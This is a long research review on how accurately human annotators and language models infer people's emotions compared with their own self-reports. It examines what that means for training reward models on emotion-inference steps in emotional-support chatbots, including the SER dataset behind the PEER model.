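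In these experiments both targets and observers had to put feelings into words, which may have given verbal information an unfair advantage. *Unpacking the Informational Bases of Empathic Accuracy* (Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner, 2009) tested this possibility with the slider. The average correlation was 0.47 for observers who could see and hear the target, 0.31 for those who could only hear and 0.21 for those who could only see. Sound still helped more than pictures, but this time removing the picture lowered the average correlation by about a third. The experiment did not separate words from tone of voice.

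In one study, the most useful cue depended on the feeling being expressed. Expressive people differed from others in their faces and posture when telling negative stories, and in their use of emotional words when telling positive ones. Observers who could only hear the storytellers judged expressive people's feelings slightly more accurately than others' in positive stories, but not in negative ones. Text chat also hides faces and posture, so a reader may miss the signs by which an expressive person normally reveals distress.

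Hodges and Kezer (2021), in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, measured how much observers use a speaker's words. They interviewed nine men who had grown up in the Middle East and were studying in the United States, and 326 White American students then guessed the men's thoughts and feelings at chosen moments. Coders rated how closely each guess resembled what the man had just said. Guesses closer to his words were more accurate. This effect appeared whether or not the men were saying what they were thinking, but it was about three times as strong when they were.

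But the men's words were a limited guide to their thoughts. On a scale from 0 to 3, the match between what they said and what they reported thinking averaged 0.73. One man told the interviewer that he did not like to describe himself, while thinking about a maxim he had recently coined, "don't follow yourself". The observers' average accuracy was 9% of the maximum. People who label a support chat therefore have the best single source of information, the person's words, but these can leave out most of what is on the person's mind. Someone typing to a chatbot may put more of her feelings into words than someone in an interview, since she knows that the chatbot has only her words to go on.

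### Choosing and training observers

If a developer wants to improve labels by hiring especially empathetic annotators, questionnaires are a poor way to find them. Vilas and colleagues, like Zaki and colleagues, found no relationship between how empathetic observers believed they were and how accurately they rated the targets. Rum and Perry's review includes a study that found the same result both in 145 people with schizophrenia and in 45 people without it.

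People's beliefs about their own empathy can be misleading. In *Not As Good as You Think?*, Devlin, Zaki and colleagues (2014) asked 121 young adults to rate the feelings of four people on video. Participants who generally felt more positive emotion described themselves as more empathetic, but they were less accurate about the saddest person, who was talking about the death of a parent. When Devlin and colleagues scored upward and downward changes in feeling separately, these participants were better at noticing when a person telling a happy story began to feel even happier. An annotator's accuracy may therefore depend on whether his mood resembles that of the person he is rating.

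Effort makes some difference. Ickes told Bye that women do better when researchers remind them that people expect women to be empathetic, and that men catch up when researchers pay them for accuracy. He also said that feedback can raise accuracy for a particular target by about 10% within a session. Few training methods have helped, but Hodges and colleagues suggest that feedback may be an exception. However, feedback means telling observers what the target really thought or felt, which annotators who label transcripts never learn. Practice can make them faster and more consistent without correcting any mistaken assumptions they started with.

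### Following the changes but missing the level

A correlation shows whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, but not whether they are at the same level. In the invented example below, a target and three observers use the nine-point scale, where 5 is neutral.

| Moment | Target | Observer A | Observer B | Observer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
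| 4 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Average error | | 3.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Correlation with target | | 1.00 | 0.67 | undefined |

Observer A rates the target three points too low at every moment. He never gives a positive rating, even though she feels good at three of the five moments. His correlation is still perfect, because his ratings change when hers do and by the same amount. Observer B is much closer to her actual ratings but has a lower correlation. Observer C gives the same rating throughout, so his correlation is undefined, although he is closer to the target on average than A.

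Researchers who study changes in feeling have good reason to ignore the level, because people use rating scales differently and one person's 6 may be another's 7. But an emotion-inference step usually makes a claim about the level. If A were labelling steps, he would reject "She feels happy" at the moment when the target rated her feelings an 8. An average correlation of 0.62 therefore does not measure how often such labels would be right.

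The psychologists Tessa West and David Kenny proposed a way to keep these things apart in 2011, which they called the truth and bias model. In simplified form, it describes an observer's judgement at moment *i* as

$$J_i - \bar{T} = b + t\,(T_i-\bar{T}) + c\,B_i + e_i$$

Here *J*ᵢ is the observer's judgement, *T*ᵢ is the target's own rating and *T̄* is the average of the target's ratings. The directional bias, *b*, is how far the observer's judgements are too high or too low on average. Tracking, *t*, is how much the judgement moves when the target's rating moves by one point. *B*ᵢ is anything else that might influence the observer, such as his own mood, measured from its average, and *c* is the strength of that influence. Random error is *e*ᵢ.

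If nothing else influences the three observers, A has a bias of −3 and perfect tracking (*t* = 1). B has no bias, but his ratings change by only 0.3 points when the target's change by 1. C has neither bias nor tracking. A developer could correct A's ratings by adding 3 to each, if there were enough self-reports to reveal the bias. Adding a constant would not help C, who has not noticed any of the changes.

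Ickes gave Bye a real example of directional bias. Men who abused their wives tended to assume that women constantly have critical and rejecting thoughts about men. When these men watched a distraught woman talk to a therapist about her marriage, they felt contempt and inferred her thoughts less accurately than other husbands did. In this model, *B* could stand for such an assumption.

### Knowing what people usually feel

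Observers can also be right about someone without learning anything from that person. Suppose the target in the table was talking about a surprise party, and that most people who tell such a story would rate their feelings 5, 7, 8, 6 and 4. An observer who never watched the recording could enter those typical ratings. His correlation with the target would be 0.90, even though he would be wrong at both moments when her feelings differed from most people's. If *B* in the truth and bias model stands for the typical ratings, *c* is 1 for this observer and *t* is 0.

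Zaki and colleagues compared their correlations with zero, so their 0.47 includes whatever observers gained from knowing how such stories usually go. Ickes gave a rough estimate of this advantage for his own method, telling Bye that people who have only a general sense of the conversation and stereotypes about the person score about 5%. On that estimate, about a quarter of strangers' 20% could come from general knowledge, and the rest would have to come from the target.

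Stereotypes can therefore make guesses more accurate. When observers guessed the thoughts of new mothers, those who assumed that the women were tired, loved their babies and found their lives transformed did better than those who relied less on such ideas. Hodges and Kezer expected stereotypes to make guesses about their Middle Eastern targets less accurate, because they thought the stereotypes would be hostile and wrong. But more stereotyped guesses were again more accurate. A separate group of students had supplied the stereotypes, including that the men were hard-working or liked to eat and talk with friends. Many were neutral or flattering, so the experiment doesn't show that hostile stereotypes would help.

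Friends can use what they know about each other instead of general ideas about people. *Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy* discusses a 1992 experiment in which male friends read each other better than male strangers did. The friends' advantage came mainly from knowing about events in each other's lives outside the laboratory. They were also more alike and more involved in the conversation, but neither difference explained the advantage. An annotator who reads a single chat from a stranger lacks this knowledge and must fill the gaps with ideas about people in general.

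Relying on typical reactions makes step labels more accurate for typical people and less accurate for others, such as the 30 grateful but distressed targets in the earlier example. An average score does not show this difference. To find out whether annotators can read individuals, researchers would have to compare the annotators' labels with labels from people who know only the situation, and look separately at targets whose feelings were unusual.

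### The judges' share of the score

Ickes's method also uses judges to decide whether a guess matches the target's report. Their task is easier than an annotator's, since they compare two texts and don't need to guess what anyone felt. But they must still decide how similar two feelings are. Hall and Schmid Mast's judges, for example, thought being calm was similar enough to being bored for one point, and other judges might disagree.

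Small differences in how strictly guesses are scored can change the results considerably. If an observer makes ten guesses, of which one matches exactly, two match partly and seven miss, the score is 4 out of 20 points, or 20%. If a more lenient team gives one point each for two of the misses, the score rises to 30%. That increase is as large as the gap Ickes reports between strangers and close friends, although the observer's guesses are the same. Comparisons within an experiment, where the same rules apply to everyone, are safer than comparisons between laboratories.

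Judges in the same laboratory do not always agree either. The total scores from Hall and Schmid Mast's two judges correlated at 0.86. In the couples experiment, the judges' reliability, where 1 is perfect consistency, was between 0.67 and 0.74, and Hodges and Kezer report values between 0.64 and 0.79 for their teams. By the same formula used to calculate the upper limit on the validity of annotators' labels, a reliability of 0.67 means that the couples' scores cannot correlate above about 0.82 with any other measure, such as relationship satisfaction.

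Continuous rating needs no judges, because a computer can compare two series of numbers. However, the numbers do not show whether a negative feeling was anger or grief. Scoring an inference such as "relieved but still anxious" against the target's own words requires judges, either people or language models.

### What the target's report leaves open

Neither design can show whether the targets were right about themselves. If a man writes that he was bored when he was really hurt, an observer who recognizes the hurt gets no points. Psychologists have reasons to doubt some self-reports, but they score empathic accuracy as if every self-report were correct.

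In both designs, the target gives the report while watching the recording, which can make observers look more accurate than they are. A woman who sees herself laugh on the screen may conclude that she must have been enjoying herself, and raise her rating. An observer who sees the same laugh will do the same. Their ratings then agree because both people have interpreted the same video, whatever she felt at the time. Hall and Schmid Mast told their targets to report only what they distinctly remembered from the conversation, not anything that first occurred to them while watching. This should reduce the problem, but no one can check how well people followed the instruction. Memory errors unrelated to the video would instead make observers look less accurate than they are.

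Studies also lose some of the people they film before anyone tries to read their emotions. Zaki and colleagues filmed 14 people, but two did not allow their recordings to be used, and a third person's ratings of their own feelings varied too little to analyse. The others had chosen events they were comfortable describing on camera. People who hide their feelings are probably rarer in these experiments than among users of a support chatbot, who may be writing to it because they have told no one else.

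## Annotators and language models compared with people's own reports

Outside the laboratory, it is harder to check how well annotators infer people's emotions, because few collections of posts or chats include the writers' own reports of what they felt. Some recent studies have collected both writers' reports and annotators' labels for the same texts, and several also tested language models.

### Social media posts labelled by their authors

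Li and colleagues asked 123 social media users in the United States to submit their own posts from the past year, yielding 729 usable posts. For each post, the user marked every emotion it expressed from a list of 27, or chose "neutral". Six annotators then labelled a screenshot of each post using the same list. Three of them shared the user's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) did the same task. The researchers took a majority vote within each group and compared it with the user's labels.

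They measured the match with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Suppose that authors mark joy on 100 posts, annotators mark it on 80, and 30 posts get the label from both. Precision is the share of the annotators' labels that the authors confirm, 30 out of 80, or 0.375. Recall is the share of the authors' labels that the annotators find, 30 out of 100, or 0.30. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} = \frac{2\times 0.375\times 0.30}{0.375+0.30}\approx 0.33$$

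A perfect match scores 1. Annotators get no credit for leaving joy unmarked when the post's author also left it unmarked, so they can't raise the score by rarely using a label. The figures below are averages over all emotions, with rare emotions counting as much as common ones.

| Labels from | Precision | Recall | F1, 28 categories | F1, seven broad groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
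| Annotators unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Five language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The models did better than the annotators because they found more of the emotions that authors had marked. The models often marked more emotions than the author did, but authors confirmed about the same share of the models' labels as of the annotators' labels. Annotators who resembled the author did slightly better than other annotators. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race hardly changed the results. A developer would therefore gain only a little by matching annotators to users.

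Kappa between authors' own labels and outside labels ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Anger, love and sadness were among the best matched, and relief was among the worst for both annotators and models. Relief was also among the emotions annotators agreed on least with one another, by a measure that isn't inflated when an emotion is rarely marked. They all gave the same answer about relief on 78% of posts, but mostly because hardly anyone marked it.

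Posts that contained words such as "happy" or "thank you" were easy to label. Posts with few emotional words were among the hardest. In one, the author introduced a pet dove called Toki and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Other hard posts came from Reddit discussions that the annotators could not see in full. In many cases the wording sounded emotional but the author had chosen "neutral". Authors chose "neutral" for 6.3% of posts, while the models' majority vote was "neutral" for only 0.1%.

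The writers of the posts reported which emotions each post expressed, which need not be what they felt. Someone can announce a new job with excitement while dreading it, and correctly mark the post as excited. Readers probably recognize what a writer meant to express more easily than what she kept to herself, so their labels could match private feelings even less well than they matched these reports. The posts were also between a day and a year old when their writers labelled them. Writers who had forgotten how they felt may have worked it out from the text, as the annotators did, which would make the two sets of labels more alike.

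### Thanks in customer-service chats

Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, measured observer agreement and target-observer agreement on the same messages. They asked 179 participants to play customers with a problem, for example with an airline or a phone company, and to write to what they were told was a chatbot. A person actually wrote the replies and tried to steer each chat towards a positive, neutral or negative ending. Each participant had 12 chats over about an hour and a half, then labelled their own messages from the first chat. They could choose from ten emotions, "neutral" and "label not found". Three annotators labelled the same conversations, 838 messages in all.

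The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle several labels per message. It is also 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The annotators' agreement with one another was 0.61, but their average agreement with the participants was 0.21.

Gratitude is the most striking case. The annotators agreed on it almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.96, probably because customers say "thank you" in so many words. But among the messages that either a participant or an annotator had marked as grateful, both had done so in only 28%. In 56%, only the annotator had. Together with the number of times annotators used the label, these figures imply roughly the following counts for an average annotator:

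| | Participant: grateful | Participant: not grateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator: grateful | 45 | 91 | 136 |
| Annotator: not grateful | 26 | 676 | 702 |
| Total | 71 | 767 | 838 |

Participants confirmed about a third of the annotators' gratitude labels. Kappa between annotator and participant is about 0.36. The correlation is about 0.39, although the annotators' reliability would allow up to 0.98, so the labels are highly reliable but not very valid.

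Relief had the opposite problem, because participants reported it but the annotators seldom noticed it. The annotators used the label only 13 times in total, with a kappa of 0.07, and often labelled messages as grateful when the participant had reported relief. Labat and colleagues did not test True or False judgments, but an annotator asked to mark the step "The customer feels relieved" that way might still accept it, because someone can be both relieved and grateful.

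Some of the mismatch may have causes other than misreading. Only the annotators were trained to use the labels. For example, of the messages that anyone labelled "desire", 91% got that label only from the annotator. A customer who asks for a refund may not think of wanting one as an emotion, but an annotator following the definitions would label it. Participants also had 11 more chats before they labelled the first one, so they may have forgotten how they felt.

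This explanation fits the gratitude labels less well, since people know what gratitude means. But the participants were only playing customers, with no real flight or phone bill at stake, and may have typed their thanks as a courtesy. People with real problems might mean their thanks more often. But real users of a support chatbot can also be polite without feeling grateful, and no one could have told from the annotators' near-perfect agreement that participants had felt anything else.

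### Language models as readers

*GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (Tak and Gratch, 2024) is an early test of whether a model's judgments of emotion are closer to the writer's or to readers'. It used 1,200 descriptions of events that the writers had experienced. The writer and five readers of each description had picked an emotion and answered 21 questions about the event, such as how sudden or pleasant it was. GPT-4 answered the same questions. On pleasantness, its agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.80 with the writers and 0.91 with the average of the readers. It was closer to the average reader than to the writer on 20 of the 21 questions, and its choice of emotion was also closer to the readers'. Tak and Gratch conclude that GPT-4 had learned the viewpoint of a general observer.

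The comparison is somewhat unfair to the authors. An average of five ratings contains less random error than one rating, so any good rater will tend to match the average more closely. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* ratings when a single rating has reliability *r*:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

Single readers agreed with one another at 0.743 on pleasantness, so the average of five readers has a reliability of about 0.935. That average agreed with the authors at 0.813. If we treat these figures as correlations, a single reader would agree with the author at about 0.813 × √(0.743/0.935), or 0.72, which is almost the same as the 0.74 between two readers. Readers therefore agreed with an author about as well as they agreed with each other on how pleasant an event was, a much better result than in the customer-service chats. These authors had set out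 to describe what happened to them, which usually makes it clear whether the event was pleasant. GPT-4 matched the authors about as well as the average of five readers did.

*Reading between the lines* (Oded, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4, Claude and Gemini with 127 students at judging the emotions of people filmed describing emotional events from their own lives. The models read transcripts, while the students either read the same transcripts or watched the videos. The models were at least as accurate as the students, both for positive emotions and for negative ones. The researchers suggest that words alone can support accurate judgements, and that people may not make full use of them.

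Shu, Joshi and colleagues report a less favourable result in *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2026). They collected about 33,700 Reddit posts in which people had named their own emotions, in phrases such as "I feel" followed by an emotion word. The posts contained 251 different emotion words. The researchers hid the word in each post and asked 14 language models to supply it. GPT-4o, the best of the models that follow instructions, gave the exact word in 31% of cases, or 36% when shown four similar examples.

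Exact matching counts "grateful" as wrong when the author wrote "thankful", so the researchers also compared the words by their associations with eight basic emotions and with positive and negative sentiment. GPT-4o's word matched the author's on all ten associations in 39% of cases, and in 44% when it was given similar examples. The models overused a few words, such as "anxious", "frustrated" and "overwhelmed", where people had used more varied ones. They also tended to choose milder words, such as "angry" for "furious".

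GPT-4o did no better with whole posts than with segments about a quarter as long. When seven models were told to think step by step, their average share of exact matches fell from 21% to 17%, though GPT-4o's hardly changed. Part of the fall occurred because some of the smaller models stopped answering in the required format when they reasoned. Written reasoning is evidently not enough to recover the word a person used for their own emotion, though models trained specifically to reason about emotions might do better.

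*UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes a research competition entry that used GPT-5, the newest model in these comparisons. Service workers in the United States had answered "How are you feeling?" with a short essay or a list of words, and had rated how pleasant and how energetic their feelings were. After being given examples of such texts with their ratings, GPT-5 predicted the ratings of new texts with correlations of 0.67 for pleasantness and 0.55 for energy, compared with 0.56 and 0.30 for a much simpler language model. These workers had been asked to put their feelings into words, and nearly half of the texts contained only words for feelings, whereas someone who thanks a chatbot isn't trying to describe her feelings.

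### Why some results look better than others

| Study | What the models read | Models tested | Match with the writer's or speaker's own account | Human readers on the same material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Social media posts | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | F1 of 0.40 over 28 categories | 0.28 to 0.32 |
| Tak and Gratch | Descriptions of events | GPT-4 | Agreement of 0.80 on pleasantness | 0.81 for the average of five |
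| Oded and colleagues | Transcripts of personal stories | GPT-4, Claude, Gemini | As accurate as people, or more so | 127 participants |
| Shu and colleagues | Reddit posts with the emotion word hidden | GPT-4o and 13 others | Exact word in 31% to 36% of cases for GPT-4o | No comparison |
| Hryhoryeva and colleagues | Answers to "How are you feeling?" | GPT-5 | Correlation of 0.67 on pleasantness | No comparison |

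Part of the difference comes from how finely a study divides emotions. A model that labels a "disheartened" person "sad" has the wrong word but would give nearly the right rating on a scale from unpleasant to pleasant. In Li and colleagues' data, the same labels for the same posts score higher after the researchers merge 28 categories into seven, with the models' F1 rising from 0.40 to 0.54. Even then, annotators and models often chose an emotion from a different group than the post's author had, so the mismatches are not all between similar emotions.

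In an emotion-inference step, "the user feels bad" is easier to get right than "the user feels relieved but still anxious", but it helps the chatbot less in choosing a reply. Pleasantness is a coarse measure, so a correlation of 0.67 on it is little evidence that a model could label the more specific statement correctly.

How well others can judge a person's feelings also depends on the material. People who tell a story about an important event usually explain what happened and why it mattered, while a short post may assume that the reader already knows. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) found a large effect of this kind in recorded monologues. A language model, gpt-oss-20B, first rated each monologue's personal significance to the speaker from 1 to 5, then judged how pleasant the speaker's feelings were. The researchers compared its pleasantness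 judgements with the speakers' own ratings.

Their measure, the concordance correlation, also penalizes ratings that are too high or too low overall:

$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\,\text{cov}(X,Y)}{\text{var}(X)+\text{var}(Y)+(\bar X-\bar Y)^2}$$

Observer A in the earlier nine-point example, who was always three points too low, had a perfect ordinary correlation but would have a concordance of only 0.31. Concordance is therefore a better guide to whether a step label about the level of a feeling would be right. The model's concordance with the speakers was 0.80 for monologues with a significance of 5, 0.49 at a significance of 4, and near zero at 1 or 2. Since the same model rated the significance, it may have given high ratings to monologues in which the feelings were easier to see. The researchers checked only a tenth of the ratings for obvious errors. Still, a model that infers emotions well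 from moving stories may do no better than chance on remarks that matter little to the speaker.

The remaining difference is the standard the models are compared with. Oded and colleagues compare them with people, who are far from perfect at this task, so a model could match people and still make many mistakes. Shu and colleagues compare their models only with the authors' words. In Li and colleagues' study, which allows both comparisons, the models did better than the annotators but still missed half of the emotions that the authors had marked.

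Most of these models are now several generations old. Within each model family that Shu and colleagues tested, larger models did better, and newer models would probably score higher on all of these tests. Better models can learn more about how people usually write when they feel a certain way, but they can't learn from a polite message what its writer chose to leave out. Their answers would therefore be closer to the writer's own account but might not match it.

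### Judging a reply instead of a feeling

Studies of supportive conversations often report much higher agreement, which readers could easily mistake for evidence that models understand users' feelings. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) used 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. Three communication experts, a larger group of crowdworkers and three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) rated the supportive replies. The raters answered 21 questions from four rating schemes, including whether the supporter gave practical advice or turned the conversation to himself.

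The experts' median kappa across the questions was 0.58, and the median between the experts and Gemini was 0.60. These kappas are weighted, so a one-point disagreement on a scale lowers them less than a larger one. The experts' kappa ranged from 0.11 to 0.84 across the questions. It was high where the answer was plain in the text, with 0.77 for practical advice and 0.76 for attempts to explore the other person's experiences. It was only 0.29 for whether the reply communicated an understanding of those experiences and feelings. Kumar and colleagues explain that agreement tends to be lower when raters must judge the speaker's intentions or the listener's emotional state, which they cannot observe in a transcript.

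If three experts and a model agree that the chatbot didn't ask the woman who is alone for the holidays any questions, they are almost certainly right, because they can see all the relevant facts. But agreement that she is happy would only show that they interpret her thanks the same way.

The distinction holds even when raters agree well. Of the four schemes, experts agreed most on the one that asks how far a reply would make the other person feel understood, validated or cared for, with a mean kappa of 0.60. But they were predicting that person's feelings, and nobody in this comparison checked the predictions against what the person who shared the problem felt. The experts' answers to eight of the scheme's nine questions also overlapped heavily, so they may have been judging the reply as a whole rather than making separate predictions about that person.

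Newer models' ratings of replies also tend to agree. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), GPT-5.3 wrote replies to 3,000 posts in three styles and then rated them. Qwen3.8-Max, which had written none of the replies, rated them independently. The questions were about features of the reply, such as whether it endorsed the user's view of events or amplified the user's emotion. Agreement was substantial or better on most questions, although one kappa was as low as 0.36. A developer could reasonably use such a judge to reward a step like "The reply should ask how she feels about the evening" when it leads to a reply that asks. The developer would need separate evidence to trust the same judge on how she feels.

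### What the results say about the first two predictions

According to the statistical argument, a PRM trained on observers' labels should match the typical observer's judgment better than the target's own report. None of these studies involved training a PRM on emotion-inference steps, but El-Tawil and colleagues did something similar. They trained models on observers' ratings of podcast speech, then tested them on two other sets of recordings that both observers and the speakers had rated. One set was 273 unscripted monologues, which the speakers rated straight afterwards. The other was acted conversations, which the actors rated after watching themselves on video.

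| Recordings and rating | Model trained on | Concordance with observers | Concordance with speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monologues, unpleasant to pleasant | Transcripts | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Monologues, calm to excited | Sound | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Acted conversations, unpleasant to pleasant | Transcripts | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Acted conversations, calm to excited | Sound | 0.61 | 0.53 |

The models were closer to the observers in every row, as predicted. The size of the gap also fits the argument, because a model that imitates observers can match speakers only where observers do. In the acted conversations, the observers' ratings of pleasantness had a concordance of 0.78 with the speakers', and the model agreed with the speakers almost as well as with the observers. In the monologues, the observers' concordance with the speakers was only 0.35, and the transcript model's was about the same, at 0.32.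 Neither the observers' nor the model's ratings of how calm or excited the speakers felt in the monologues matched the speakers' own ratings at all.

The gap in the monologues is also partly due to observers rating short segments while each speaker gave one rating for a whole monologue of about two minutes, so the two tests were not equally difficult. The match may also be better in the acted conversations partly because the actors rated themselves from the same recording that the observers saw, and because an actor's performance is meant to be readable.

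Tak and Gratch's results support the same conclusion, but less firmly, because averaging the readers' ratings makes them easier to match. Shu and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They selected 213 posts in which GPT-4o's word differed clearly from the author's, and asked three experts on emotion which word fitted better, without telling them which was which. By majority vote, the experts chose the model's word 97 times and the author's 89 times. They judged both equally fitting 5 times and reached no majority on the other 22. If these experts had been labelling steps, they would often have rewarded the model for replacing the author's word. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.21, and many of the choices were between words that both made sense. But their preferences would not have helped identify the word the author had used.

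Li and colleagues' results fit the prediction less well, since the models matched authors' own reports better than the annotators did. But the prediction is about models trained on observers' labels, and these general-purpose models have also learned from a great deal of first-person writing. Training them further on the annotators' labels could make them worse at this task, because the annotators missed emotions that the models had identified.

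If the argument is right, such a PRM should also fail most where people feel something unusual or hide what they feel. Several results are consistent with this. Annotators mistook relieved customers for grateful ones, models almost never correctly labeled an author "neutral" when the wording was emotional, and GPT-4o replaced unusual emotion words with common ones. But any reader would make more mistakes about unusual people, so a fair test still requires comparing the PRM with a model trained on targets' reports.

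El-Tawil and colleagues came closest to such a comparison when they trained their models further on the actors' own ratings and tested them again on the monologues. For pleasantness, one transcript model's concordance with the speakers rose from 0.32 to 0.34, another's fell from 0.31 to 0.27, and the sound model's fell from 0.26 to 0.04. Actors' self-reports were evidently a poor substitute for those of people speaking for themselves. The researchers did not separate speakers with unusual feelings from the rest, so the prediction remains untested.

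Removing labels that look wrong could make the prediction impossible to test. Two researchers on Li and colleagues' team read every post and judged that the text could not reasonably justify 9.2% of the post authors' labels. Most of these labels were on posts that annotators and models had also labelled badly. The researchers kept them because an outsider can't verify whether such a label reflects what the author felt. Some may be careless clicks, but others may come from people whose words gave no sign of their feelings. Deleting the labels as errors would remove the people for whom observers' labels are predicted to fail.

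## A reward model trained on correctness labels for emotion inference

Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on human labels for emotion-inference steps and then used it to train a support model. They first posted the work in August 2025 under the name COMPEER and now call the support model PEER. Their description is detailed enough to trace a label from annotation to its effect on the model.

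### Three steps before each reply

PEER writes three reasoning steps before it answers a seeker. The history step summarizes the seeker's problem and determines whether it is time to explore it, give comfort or suggest action. The emotion step infers what the seeker feels. The strategy step selects among eight kinds of support, such as asking a further question or offering a suggestion.

In the emotion step, the model must label the seeker's overall feeling as positive, negative or neutral, and its intensity as mild, moderate or intense. It then picks one or more of 11 categories: joy, trust, anticipation, fear, anger, disgust, sadness, anxiety, depression, shame and neutral. The list doesn't include relief or loneliness. For a seeker who is relieved but still lonely, the model could choose both joy and sadness, but it would still have to give the overall feeling a single label.

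To get steps for people to label, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write the three steps and a reply for conversations from existing collections. The dataset, SER (Structured Empathetic Reasoning), contains 5,560 dialogues with four labels each. Three mark the steps True or False, and the fourth compares GPT-4o's reply with the original. They used 4,986 dialogues for training and 574 for testing.

### What the annotators could see

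Twenty trained annotators, recruited through a crowdsourcing platform, labelled the data. Two of them judged each item independently, and if they disagreed, a third joined them and the majority decided. Wang and colleagues excluded samples on which no two annotators agreed. This could happen with the replies, where annotators had four options, but not with the True/False questions, where at least two of three answers must match. Every remaining dialogue has all four labels, so they apparently dropped the whole dialogue when all three annotators disagreed about its reply. This may have removed some of the harder conversations, which would make agreement on the remaining steps look slightly better.

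The retained step labels have a kappa of 0.69. Since 23% of the step labels in the test set are False, this means that two annotators agree on about 89% of steps, which is respectable for such material. Labels this reliable could correlate with seekers' self-reports at 0.83 at most, by the square-root rule described earlier. The kappa covers all three steps together, so agreement on the emotion step alone could be lower.

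Annotators labelled the steps True or False because Wang and colleagues regard the correctness of reasoning as "relatively objective" and the quality of a reply as "more subjective". This is plausible for much of the history step, since annotators can read in the transcript whether the seeker is alone for the holidays or whether the supporter has already suggested a video call. It is much less plausible for the emotion step, which no annotator could check. Annotators could say that two replies were equally good or both bad, but the True/False labels gave them no way to answer "cannot tell" when they thought a seeker might be happy or might just be polite.

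According to the instructions, annotators had the conversation so far and a photo of the seeker's face to help them recognize emotions. They had to judge the emotion step by combining "visual cues and historical dialogue". The instructions don't mention any statement by the seeker about what she felt, apart from what she wrote in the chat. Annotators also had to mark a step False if anything in it was wrong, so a False label on an emotion step can mean that the stated feeling, its intensity or its cause was wrong.

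The example of the woman who is alone for the holidays is based on one of the two that Wang and colleagues published with the instructions. In the original, the annotator rejected GPT-4o's statement that she mainly showed negative emotions of moderate intensity, including loneliness, sadness and frustration. The annotator explained that her emotions "have shifted to a positive state, showing happiness".

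The label may well be right, because she had just said she enjoyed strategy games and would try the supporter's suggestions right away, and GPT-4o's step mentions nothing positive. But her words don't fully support the explanation. Earlier in the chat she said her mind kept fixating on how lonely she felt, and she welcomed the games because they could take her mind off things, which suggests they were a distraction from a problem she still had. The annotator may also have seen a smile in the photo, but people smile out of politeness or relief as well as happiness.

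In the same example, the history and strategy steps are also labelled False because the annotator considered the conversation finished. The annotator preferred the reply "Alright, I hope you have a pleasant day!" to a question about what made it hard for her to keep in touch with friends and family. All four labels are based on the annotator's reading of her thanks as the end of the matter, so they share the same mistake if she was still lonely.

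The other published example is easier to label because the seeker describes her own mood, so the annotator needs much less guesswork. The seeker, a student who has just finished her exams, says that things are pretty good. GPT-4o's output describes her as relieved and content, and the annotator marks the step True.

### Conversations without a person behind them

A developer could in principle check a label against the target's own account, but many of the conversations behind SER have no real target. Wang and colleagues drew on nine published collections and note that language models generated some of the dialogues. *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026) describes the pipeline behind ExTES (8,700 dialogues), which used a language model to add scenarios and support strategies. For SmileChat (10,600 dialogues), ChatGPT expanded single exchanges into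 long conversations. A real person may have written the opening question in such a dialogue, but nobody felt the gratitude that the "seeker" expresses at the end. The largest collection, AvaMERG (24,700 dialogues), is built around avatars.

The researchers used another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, to remove incoherent dialogues and those with recognizable signs of machine writing. This removed more than 23% of the data. The remaining conversations are more natural, but a well-written machine dialogue passes the filter as easily as a human one.

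When a language model has written the seeker's lines, there can be no self-report of the seeker's feelings. Annotators can still judge which feeling the text best supports, as readers do for a character in a novel, but they have no real person's feelings to check their judgments against.

ESConv, in which people certainly wrote both sides of the conversation, contributed about 1,300 dialogues to the pool. Even if all of them had ended up in SER, they would make up less than a quarter of it.

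### What ESConv's seekers reported

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) built ESConv, the dataset described in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, by paying crowdworkers to chat in pairs, one as the seeker and the other as a trained supporter. Before the chat, the seeker chose one of seven emotions and rated its intensity from 1 to 5. During the chat, the seeker gave the supporter's messages one to five stars for helpfulness, and afterwards rated the emotion's intensity again. The average intensity fell from 4.04 to 2.14. The dataset includes these ratings, as *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of emotional-support systems, also notes, so anyone who builds on ESConv can use them.

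The emotions that ESConv seekers chose before chatting could have served as a criterion for the emotion step at the start of a conversation. All seven (anxiety, depression, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and shame) are among PEER's 11 categories. A developer could have annotators or a model infer the emotion from the first few messages, then compare the answer with the seeker's choice. This would be informative because people don't always open with what they feel. One seeker, who had just rated their anxiety at the maximum intensity of 5, answered the supporter's "How are you tonight?" with "Very good thanks".

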